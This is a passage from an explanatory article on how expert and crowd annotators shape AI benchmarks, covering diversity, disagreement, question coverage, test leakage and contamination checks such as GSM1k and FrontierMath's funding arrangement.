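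Later the same month, Surge AI, another company that sells expert-made data, published *DAYJOB* (2026), in which tax experts turned situations from practice into 50 assignments. The files included conflicting records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. That figure is much lower than Mercor's average scores, but the two aren't comparable because an attempt had to meet at least 95% of the criteria to pass.

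One of Surge AI's examples shows what a specialist can add to a task. A woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To get a large tax break, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify, but she will lose the tax break if the sale is delayed past August 2027. She doesn't ask about this deadline. OpenAI's Astra didn't mention it in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time.

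An experienced tax adviser knows what clients forget to ask and can make that part of the test, while a writer without tax experience might have included only the client's question.

### Everyday requests and tidy problems

Specialists are less suited to writing test questions when the test is meant to represent ordinary users. A parent might ask a chatbot, "is 10ml of the pink stuff ok, she's about 3 stone". A good reply has to ask how strong the medicine is and treat the weight as a guess. A pharmacist writing a question about the same problem will probably give the weight in kilograms and the strength in milligrams, which removes much of the difficulty.

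Experts can also invent problems that no client would bring. ExpertQA required some hypothetical scenarios, and the linguists who tried to fool a question-answering model accepted that some of their questions were unlikely in ordinary use.

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, found that the source of the questions can change which system looks better. They compared BM25, a standard search method based on matching words, with a system that had learned to find relevant passages. They used five sets of questions:

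- In two sets, the writers already knew the answers. Crowd workers wrote one set while looking at the passages, and quiz enthusiasts wrote the other. BM25 did better on both.
- In the other three sets, people had asked because they wanted to know, mostly by typing into a search engine. The learned system did better on all three, by up to 19 points.

A likely reason is that people who have just read an answer tend to reuse its words in the question, which helps a system that matches words. The sets also differed in other ways, and the study covers search, not requests to chatbots. Still, knowing their subject did not make the quiz enthusiasts' questions work like those of people who needed an answer. Anyone who writes a question and its answer key together, including an expert, could have the same problem.

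Real users' requests come without an answer key. A parent who asks about a dose can't check the reply, so the team building the test would still need a pharmacist to decide what a safe answer must include.

### When annotators submit a model's text as their own

People recruited to write test items may have a language model write them instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They recorded whether workers typed or pasted their text, and trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

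In a larger follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used language models when given no instructions about them. Asking workers not to use models and blocking copy and paste cut the rate by about half. Summaries written with models were good but more alike.

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of the Prolific participants they surveyed said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Some people may not have wanted to admit it, so the true share could be higher.

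All three studies cover short pieces of general writing, and few comparable measurements exist for paid experts. Experts may be more careful because project staff know their names and can stop hiring them. But a long professional task takes hours to write, so a chatbot can save an expert far more time than it saves someone writing a short summary. GDPval's interviews and background checks can confirm that someone is an accountant, but not that they wrote the task themselves.

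Software that detects AI writing is a poor basis for accusing individuals. Suppose models wrote 10 of 100 submissions, and a detector catches eight of them but also flags 5% of the 90 that people wrote. It would flag 12 or 13 submissions, and more than a third of those accusations would be false.

Open use of a model is easier to assess. The submission site for Agents' Last Exam includes AI tools that help experts complete their proposals. GDPval used models to flag possible faults in tasks, but told the experts to treat the comments as suggestions and left any changes to them. A model can improve an engineer's description of a real project without making the files or the problem less authentic, but if it invents the project, the engineer provides little of what the team hired them for. An expert who pastes a draft into a chatbot may also expose the item before the test.

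How much a model's rewording matters depends on what the benchmark measures. It may do little harm to a tax calculation, but it could ruin a test of the way worried parents phrase questions about medicine.

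## Which pool gives a more diverse test?

Neither pool is more diverse in every respect. Crowd platforms make it easier to find people with different backgrounds, which matters most when annotators judge something like offensiveness. Experts can cover specialised subjects that a crowd can't. The variety of writing habits depends mainly on how many people write the questions and how evenly they share the work. Some well-known crowd datasets had little of this variety because a handful of workers wrote most of the questions.

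A project can increase one kind of diversity while reducing another. Twenty pharmacists from twenty countries might disagree about how to advise a worried parent, but all their questions would be about pharmacy. If one of them wrote most of the questions, the test would also largely reflect that person's habits.

### When a few people write most of the questions

Crowd projects often screen many workers and then rely heavily on the best ones. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three crowd-written datasets. The five most prolific workers on each wrote about 70% of CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge), 53% of OpenBookQA (a set of science questions) and 22% of MNLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another).

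Writing habits become a problem when they give away the answer. For example, the quickest way to write a sentence that contradicts another is often to add "not" or "nobody". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the sentences they were responding to. The classifier still chose the right label for about 53% of MNLI and 67% of a similar dataset. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

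Many workers shared those habits. Geva and colleagues looked for habits that belonged to individuals, using the language model BERT in three experiments:

- **Naming the writer.** When they told BERT who had written each question, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. A rise of 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA could have been chance.
- **Guessing the writer.** BERT recognised the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91. It did much worse on MNLI, with scores below 0.5.
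- **Testing on new writers.** They trained BERT on most of the writers and tested it on five others who had written few questions. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size, in all five groups they tried. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

New writers' questions might simply have been harder. To check, Geva and colleagues held out each prolific writer's questions, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so BERT could answer more of these questions once it had trained on examples of that person's writing. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI.

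Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test questions. This matters less for current language models, because developers often test them without first training them on thousands of questions by the same writers. But a score based on a few writers' questions is less certain, even if the model has never seen their work.

### Why 1,000 questions may be worth only 290

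Suppose 20 people write 50 questions each. A writer's questions tend to resemble each other, so a model that gets one right is slightly more likely to get the others right. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per writer, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two questions by the same writer. If ρ is 0.05, D is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 1,000 questions then carry about as much information as 290 independent ones (1,000 / 3.45). For a model that scores 70%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 2.8 points to 5.3.

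Asking the same people for more questions barely helps. If each of the 20 writers wrote 100, the 2,000 questions would be worth about 336 independent ones, and the total could never exceed 20 / 0.05 = 400 however many they wrote. If 200 people wrote five questions each, the 1,000 questions would be worth about 833.

The loss is larger when some writers contribute more questions than others. The formula still works if m becomes the sum of the squares of the writers' question counts, divided by the total number of questions. With 132 writers contributing equally, 1,000 questions would be equivalent to about 750 independent ones. If the top five wrote the same shares as in CommonsenseQA and the other 127 split the rest evenly, the 1,000 questions would be equivalent to about 170.

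The correlation of 0.05 is an illustration, and a team can estimate the real figure only if it records who wrote each question. The calculation also assumes that the score should apply to questions other people might write. The correlation doesn't matter to anyone interested only in these 1,000 questions.

### Whose judgement of harm?

Annotators' backgrounds matter more when they give opinions. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They recruited 123 American raters, aiming for a balance of ethnicities and ages, and had each rater judge every conversation. After dropping 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 judgements per conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

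A specialist in online safety also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. These experts also write the guidelines for safety raters, so they may have been applying company policy more strictly rather than noticing harm that the crowd had missed.

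Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with AI-generated images in *Whose View of Safety?*. They used Prolific to recruit 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, each defined by gender, age range and ethnicity. They then used attention checks to exclude low-quality raters, which left 637 people for the main results. The raters scored 1,000 images and their prompts for harm, and each person saw about 50. The table shows how likely a rater from one group was to give a higher score than a rater from another, where 50% means no difference.

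| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 55% | 52% |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Ages 18–27 higher than 44 and over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The differences were statistically significant but small, and overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a chance-corrected scale. Knowing a person's group therefore barely helps predict how that person will rate an image, and one rater per group would not be enough to represent the group's views.

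Small differences can still change a safety label. Rastogi and colleagues simulated reviews by drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each panel's scores. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the all-Black, all-Latinx and all-South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the comparison panel passed. The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images that had divided earlier raters.

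*Just a strange pic* (2025) tested whether women's scores were higher because women react more strongly to images related to their own gender. It found almost the same gap between women and men after removing 350 sexual and gender-related images.

Raters trained in safety policy had already labelled Rastogi and colleagues' images. By majority vote, they missed many images that the diverse pool considered biased, but they did better on violent and explicit ones. The researchers did not know these raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the difference. In DICES, by contrast, experts flagged more than the crowd did.

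### Whose favourite model?

People also differ in which AI models they prefer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about topics they chose. They rated up to four models' replies to each opening message.

Rankings changed with the participants' location. One model fell seven places when the researchers counted only ratings from Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only ratings from Africa. Random samples of 100 people also changed the order of the top ten, so some of the regional changes may be due to chance.

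Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everyone. When only White Americans chose, the average rating across the US population was at least as good as when a representative group chose, but people who weren't White were worse off. An average score can therefore hide a worse result for a minority. Even the American sample's most popular model came first only 45% of the time when people saw it alongside three others.

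Instructions strongly affected what people talked about. Participants who chose to discuss something controversial often raised abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while those without a prompt were more likely to ask about recipes and travel. Background also had some effect, and older people were more likely to discuss elections. But most clusters of similar questions came from a demographic mix at least as varied as random sampling would produce. A team that wants more varied topics may therefore get them by changing the instructions as well as the pool.

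### When is disagreement a mistake?

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and argued that researchers too often treat disagreement as noise. Majority voting discards minority opinions, and agreement measures make a dataset look better when annotators think alike. Statistical methods that weight annotators by reliability can make this worse, because they may treat someone with an unusual cultural perspective as careless.

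Suppose 30% of one group and 80% of another consider a joke harmful. If the first group makes up four-fifths of the pool, 40% of annotators will call the joke harmful and the majority label will be "safe". If the pool is split evenly between the groups, 55% will call it harmful and the label will be "harmful", even though opinion within each group is the same.

Munir and colleagues cite a study in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. In another, students labelling tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago saw less aggression than community members did. Munir and colleagues also argue that pay can produce false agreement. Workers who lose money when their labels are rejected have a reason to guess which labels will be accepted instead of giving their own view.

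But some questions have one right answer. The child in the pharmacist's question needs 11.25 ml of paracetamol, whatever the annotator's background. In Nahum and colleagues' study, many of the crowd workers who checked texts for factual consistency seem to have missed contradictions. Keeping their labels as a minority viewpoint would only preserve the errors.

Munir and colleagues' own evidence partly supports this reply. They cite a finding that volunteers with direct experience of a subject were 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowd workers on specialised data. Accuracy is measured against a correct answer, so the volunteers' experience helped as a form of expertise. The volunteers may also have been more motivated than the paid workers.

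A single chatbot reply can raise both a question of fact, such as whether it gives a parent the right dose, and one that is partly a matter of opinion, such as whether it sounds patronising. Kirk and colleagues' participants made a similar distinction when they rated the importance of different qualities from 0 to 100. Qualities such as factual accuracy averaged 86 to 89, with fairly little variation, while reflecting the participants' own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely.

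A mistake is often hard to tell from a sincere opinion by the label alone. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in DICES. They removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but a few of these raters may really have considered every conversation safe.

Asking annotators for their reasons can help explain disagreements. The AI safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study discussed theirs, which allowed the team to separate misreadings from different views of what makes a proposal important. Projects can also publish every label along with the majority label, so that later users can choose a single answer for factual questions and compare a model with the full range of opinions on the rest.

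Researchers may have little incentive to do this. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. They found that peer reviewers may ask for agreement scores and treat a low one as a sign of poor data, even when a dataset is meant to capture disagreement.

### Choosing questions to cover a subject

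A pool of experts can cover a subject unevenly if they all write about their favourite topics. Jin and colleagues tried to prevent this in KINA, the benchmark that paid reviewers a bonus for careful work. Experts in each discipline outlined its core ideas, such as its main methods, theorems and applications. A language model then estimated how well each candidate question tested each idea, and software chose a set of questions that covered the ideas as well as possible. The coverage score is

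F(S) = Σ μ(u) × max s(q, u)

The sum is over the core ideas *u*, each with weight μ(u). The term s(q, u) ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well question *q* tests idea *u*. Only the best question in the chosen set *S* counts for each idea, so a second question on the same idea adds nothing unless it tests it better.

For example, suppose a pharmacy test can have only two questions from these four:

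| Question | Dose calculation (weight 0.5) | Drug interactions (weight 0.3) | Storage (weight 0.2) | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child's dose | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| An adult's dose | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Two medicines that interact | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Medicine left out of the fridge | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

A greedy method picks the question that adds the most at each step. It starts with the question about the child's dose. The question about the adult's dose has the second-highest score on its own but now adds nothing, while the interaction question adds 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21 and the storage question adds 0.18. The method therefore picks the interaction question next, for a total of 0.69.

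The greedy method does not always find the best set of questions, but its score is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible score. Suppose the best set has K questions. At any step, adding all K of them would close the remaining gap to the best score, so at least one of them must close 1/K of the gap or more, and the greedy pick closes at least as much. After K picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the best score, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

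The guarantee applies when the only restriction is the number of questions. KINA also had quotas for subfields and a rule against near-duplicates, and Jin and colleagues claim no general guarantee under those rules. They also say that the result concerns their coverage score and does not prove that the questions represent the discipline.

The value of a high coverage score depends on the quality of the experts' outline. A hospital pharmacist might emphasise drug interactions, while a factory pharmacist might emphasise manufacturing. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether experts in the same discipline would produce similar outlines. A typical discipline had two experts, who spent about ten hours in total on the outline and related work.

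The calculation can also miss parts of the experts' outline. In the detailed version of the method, the "ideas" in the sum are candidate questions that fit the outline well enough, so if nobody submitted a question on an important idea, its absence would not lower the score. KINA's difficulty filter could create further gaps in coverage, because it dropped questions that most of the test models could answer, and some of a discipline's central ideas are probably among the easiest.

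The finished benchmark has 899 questions across 261 subfields, an average of about 3.4 each, and some have only one. Engineering and science account for about 57% of the questions, while history and philosophy have 13 each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62% in agronomy and 15% in history, but its history result had little effect on its overall score of 50%.

### Steering experts towards neglected fields

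Teams can also correct gaps while people are still writing questions. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 161 questions about scientific images, such as photographs of gels and diagrams of proteins. The researchers surveyed experts about common work in the life sciences to set a target share of questions for each field. When a field fell short, they encouraged its experts to write more. They also checked new questions for similarity to existing ones.

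Seven main fields each made up between 12.4% and 14.3% of the questions, and a mixed category made up the remaining 4.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on evolutionary trees but only 15.9% on counting cells, so a test with more questions on trees would have given it a higher overall score. Near-equal shares make it easier to compare fields, but they may not match how often scientists see each type of image.

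Steering works only if the pool already contains the right experts. ExpertQA had to revise its list of fields, partly to keep those in which it could find enough participants. The weakness of an open call is that the balance of subjects depends on who responds. That may be one reason mathematics became the largest subject in Humanity's Last Exam.

### Are crowds really more diverse than experts?

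People often assume that crowds are diverse and experts are uniform. For writing habits, the figures from several projects point the other way:

| Dataset | Writers | Items | Average items per writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 380 crowd workers | 402,517 | 1,059 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 crowd workers | 11,096 | 84 |
| OpenBookQA | 84 crowd workers | 5,457 | 65 |
| VIALS | Up to 31 experts | 161 | At least 5 |
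| ExpertQA | 484 experts | 2,177 | 4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000, mostly experts | 2,500 | About 2.5 |

The expert datasets are much smaller, which explains part of the difference. If 30 experts wrote 5,000 questions, their dataset would have the same problem as the crowd datasets. Averages can also hide the fact that a few experts wrote many of the questions.

The assumption is more accurate for social background, but a crowd platform does not by itself provide a balanced sample. Kirk and colleagues found that Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States were mainly in Europe and North America. They set up 33 separate national studies to spread recruitment more evenly, but their sample still had too many White, Western and educated people. All participants had to speak English. Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging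 economies have only a smartphone, which rules out most annotation tasks.

Expert pools can also be narrow in education, even when their members work in very different fields. VIALS's contributors trained at institutions such as Harvard, Stanford and Oxford, and 87% had doctoral-level training. KINA recruited its reviewers from graduate students at leading universities and senior people in industry. Expert pools can still be international, as ExpertQA's was.

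Quotas can make either kind of pool more diverse, but teams need to know who their annotators are. Zhao and colleagues' interviewees reported that companies supplying annotators may withhold their locations and backgrounds, and that asking about some personal characteristics may be illegal in some countries. Quotas are also harder to fill when the required skills are scarce. One interviewee struggled to find medical experts to label X-rays and other scans even at $75 to $100 an hour, which leaves little room to select for a mix of backgrounds.

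## How do annotators cause test questions to leak?

Annotators can leak test questions by copying them from public pages, pasting drafts into chatbots or passing them to other people. Many leaks happen without any mistake by an annotator, for example when a team publishes its benchmark or a data vendor fails to protect its files. Researchers have measured parts of this problem, but none appear to have compared how often experts' and crowd workers' questions leak. The middle column of the table is therefore based mostly on reasoning about how each group works.

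| Route | Pool probably at greater risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from public pages | Crowds, though experts do it too | One project's experience |
| Pasting drafts into chatbots | Unclear | Studies measure crowd workers' chatbot use, not leakage |
| Running questions through a company's model | Experts | Argument only |
| Sharing or resale | Unclear | Argument only |
| Breaches at vendors | Experts | Confirmed incidents, but no confirmed loss of test questions |
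| Publication | Neither | Measured, but not by pool |

### Copying questions from public pages

An annotator who needs 50 questions by Friday may take some from a textbook or a revision website. A model trained on the same page may then repeat a memorized answer instead of solving the question.

M-A-P at first let the students working on *SuperGPQA* find their own sources, and its experts judged the resulting questions too easy or unreliable. Some experts also mistakenly trusted exercise websites to confirm their own answers, and M-A-P spent considerable time and money correcting this. It later allowed only experts to choose sources and asked them for a screenshot of each one. The questions became easier to check but were still not new, because the preferred sources were textbook examples and problems from websites. Students then translated the questions or turned them into multiple choice,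 which changes the wording but leaves the underlying problem much the same.

Even an original question may have an answer that is already public. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve. The model had apparently found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know the paper existed.

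For VIALS, the test of scientific images, Lau and colleagues used unpublished laboratory data and images generated with scientific software, and checked that the tasks were not already online. They also took some images from open-access papers, so a model may have seen an image before even if the question about it is new.

### What a shared wrong answer can reveal

During M-A-P's work on SuperGPQA, GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini-flash were among the models that repeated mistakes from exercise websites. M-A-P concluded that the models had probably memorised the websites' explanations.

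A correct answer is weak evidence of memorisation, because a capable model can work it out. Several models making the same mistake is more surprising, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. SuperGPQA's questions have about ten options. If three models miss a question and each picks one of the nine wrong options at random, the chance that all three pick the same one is 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1%.

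However, wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one accounts for half of all wrong answers and the other eight split the rest equally, the chance of agreement rises to about 13%. The models may also agree because they are right and the answer key is wrong, or because one model trained on text that another generated. M-A-P therefore treated a shared wrong answer as a reason for experts to review the question.

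The kind of mistake matters too. In the question about a child's dose of paracetamol, several models might answer 2.25 ml because they all misread the strength of the medicine, which is easy to do without having seen the question before. But if a revision website swapped two digits and printed 11.52 ml instead of 11.25 ml, and three models also answered 11.52 ml, copying would be the most likely explanation.

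### Pasting drafts into chatbots

Annotators who use a chatbot to improve a question send the question to the company that runs the chatbot. Depending on the account and its settings, the company may be able to train on the conversation. The risk is greater if the annotator also pastes in the reference answer.

Crowd workers use chatbots far more on some platforms than on others. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They found signs of chatbot use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked Prolific workers not to use AI, they detected no chatbot use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced answer quality. Each version of the survey had only about 50 participants, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

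These figures measure chatbot use, and only some of that use would leak questions. For instance, if 30% of question writers paste their drafts into a chatbot, half of them use accounts that permit training, and the company trains on a tenth of those conversations, 1.5% of the questions end up in training data. Only the first of these figures has much research behind it, and almost all of that research covers crowd workers, so it is unclear whether experts or crowd workers leak more questions this way.

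AI tools used to build a benchmark could also expose its hidden questions or labels. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tests for robots and similar systems, recommends checking for this risk but does not measure how often such leaks happen.

### Running questions through a company's model

A difficulty filter sends every candidate question to the models it uses. Humanity's Last Exam did this with every submission, and SuperGPQA ran its candidates through models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others. A filter usually needs to send only the question, so a company that runs one of these models would still have to find the answer, though it could pay an expert to do so.

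Teams face the same problem when they test a finished benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, kept their new set of maths problems private but had to send it to several companies to test those companies' models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but held back a small number of finished problems in case they did. A leak would be likely if a model later did much better on the problems they had sent than on the ones no company had seen.

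Whether questions leak this way depends more on the project's design than on the annotators. Expert-written benchmarks are probably at greater risk, because teams usually want questions that the strongest models get wrong, and many of those models are available only through a company's servers. Earlier projects in which crowd workers wrote questions against a live model often used models that researchers could run on their own computers. A team can still use such models if it accepts a somewhat weaker filter.

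### Sharing, resale and security breaches

Annotators who keep copies of their questions could post them online, use them in teaching or sell them to another project. There appears to be no published estimate of how often this happens.

A question's risk of leaking depends on how many people see it, not on the size of the annotator pool. If each person who sees a question has an independent 1% chance of passing it on, a question seen by one writer and two reviewers has about a 3% chance of leaking (1 − 0.99³). If ten crowd workers check it instead of two reviewers, the chance is about 10%. Experts may be less likely to share a question because the project knows their names, but they also have more uses for it; a professor, for example, might put a favourite problem in next year's exam.

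A breach can expose thousands of questions at once. In April 2026 the expert-data company Mercor confirmed that attackers had breached its systems through LiteLLM, widely used software that connects programs to AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Reports that it also exposed customers' datasets were unconfirmed.

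In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had exposed files without being attacked, by keeping material for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the 85 documents included training data and confidential instructions. Neither incident is confirmed to have exposed a benchmark. Expert-written tests may still be at greater risk from breaches, because AI companies often buy experts' work through a few large vendors.

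### Leaks after publication

Once a benchmark is public, anyone can copy it into a web page or a training dataset. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a collection of web pages used to train language models, and found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, 16.2% of those in MMLU-Pro, a harder version, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Some of these questions may have been online before the benchmarks existed, particularly those in MMLU, which students assembled from free web sources. A match also does not prove that a particular model trained on the page or remembered it.

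Developers can train on test questions by accident. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The researchers had taken both from the same source, which they had not checked because they assumed it was used only for testing. Removing the overlapping questions changed the scores of different versions of their model by between 0.7 and 22.2 points, so the leak affected some versions far more than others.

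GPQA, the graduate-level science test, leaked because of a misleading label. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how the developers of the Soofi S model tried to include paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but its only file is labeled "train" on the website that hosts it, so the developers' software added the whole test to the training data in both English and German.

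The model's scores did not reveal the mistake. During a later stage of training, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while its score on a programming test rose even more, by 18.3 points. The developers learned of the mistake only because they had published the training data and outsiders examined it. They then removed GPQA from their results and disclosed that the same error had affected three other benchmarks. The experts who wrote GPQA's questions could have done little to prevent the error.

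### When one company supplies both training data and tests

Several companies that sell training data also build benchmarks. Scale AI helped create Humanity's Last Exam, Surge AI published DAYJOB, and Handshake AI recruited VIALS's contributors from its own network. Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, published APEX-Accounting.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that AI labs and other businesses "draw on the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure". (Post-training adapts a model to particular tasks after it has learned from general text.) Foody presents this as an advantage and does not explain how Mercor separates people who write training tasks from people who write tests. Public explanations from other vendors are also hard to find.

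Test questions can leak even if nobody copies them. For example, a pharmacist might write 50 training tasks about children's medicines for an AI company, then ten questions for a public benchmark. If the pharmacist likes to test whether people confuse a single dose with a daily dose, this trap may appear in both sets. A model trained on the 50 tasks may then do better on those ten questions than on questions by another pharmacist, and a search for matching text would not detect the overlap.

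Geva and colleagues found that BERT did better on some writers' questions after training on other questions by the same writers, so this kind of leak is possible. The effect on current models could be much smaller, because they train on far more varied data.

Experts are probably more likely than crowd workers to cause this overlap, because a specialised field has fewer people to choose from. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, so the company should be able to avoid reusing people in common occupations. A vendor could assign each expert permanently to either training or testing. If it also recorded who wrote each question, it could check whether models do better on questions by people who had produced training data.

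### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

An AI company can also gain access to a test by paying for it. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The following month OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored under 2%. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public at the same time. One of Epoch's contractors then complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the connection (Fortune, 2025). Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

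Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and it has the solutions to all except a planned held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. The agreement did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and Epoch acknowledges that it should have done so more systematically.

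In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. He also pointed out that AI companies benefit from having a test their models have not seen. That gives them a reason to keep such an agreement, but outsiders cannot check whether they have. A company could also use a test to decide which skills to work on without training on its problems.

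Epoch later specified that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest set, along with their solutions. Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version with 338 problems, only 12 of them public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

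### Comparing an old test with a new one

Developers rarely publish all their training data, so outsiders often look for signs of leakage in test scores. One method is to write a new test that closely matches a public one. If a model does much better on the public test, it may have trained on some of that test's questions.

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI built a new test, GSM1k, to resemble GSM8k. GSM8k is a public set of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Annotators saw three GSM8k problems and, without using language models, wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the original answer. From 2,108 problems, the team kept 1,205 whose answers were similar in size to GSM8k's.

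The team checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8k. When 19 people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 from GSM8k. Two language models too old to have trained on GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

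Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new test, and most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it. The new problems were, if anything, slightly easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text also tended to have larger drops, which is further evidence of memorisation.

The leading models showed little or no gap, but this does not prove that they had never seen GSM8k. A model that can solve any school maths problem will do well on both tests, even if it has memorised one of them. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a gap, and they doubt that Mistral removed test questions from the training data of just one model.

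### How large does the gap have to be?

A gap can also appear by chance. If a model scores p₁ on n₁ public questions and p₂ on n₂ new ones, the 95% interval for the gap is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If each set has 200 questions and the scores are 80% and 70%, the gap is 10 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 18. That suggests a real difference, but its size is still very uncertain. With 1,000 questions in each set, the interval narrows to about 6 to 14.

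The formula treats every question as independent. If 20 people wrote ten questions each for both sets, and results on questions by the same writer have a correlation of 0.05, the interval for the smaller sets widens to about 0 to 20, so a 10-point gap could be due to chance.

A larger sample does not help if different kinds of annotators wrote the two tests. The table shows four situations. From the scores alone, a researcher could not tell the first from the fourth, or the second from the third:

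| New questions | Leakage | Public score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same difficulty | None | 80% | 80% |
| Same difficulty | Adds 10 points to the public score | 80% | 70% |
| Harder, because experts replaced crowd workers | None | 80% | 70% |
| Easier, because crowd workers replaced experts | Adds 10 points to the public score | 80% | 80% |

Both sets therefore need the same kind of annotators, working under the same instructions and the same difficulty filter. When the original pool is no longer available, the team has to test whether the two sets match in difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did. Models too old to have seen the public questions are especially useful here. If they also score 10 points lower on the new set, the new questions are probably harder.

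### Newer comparisons

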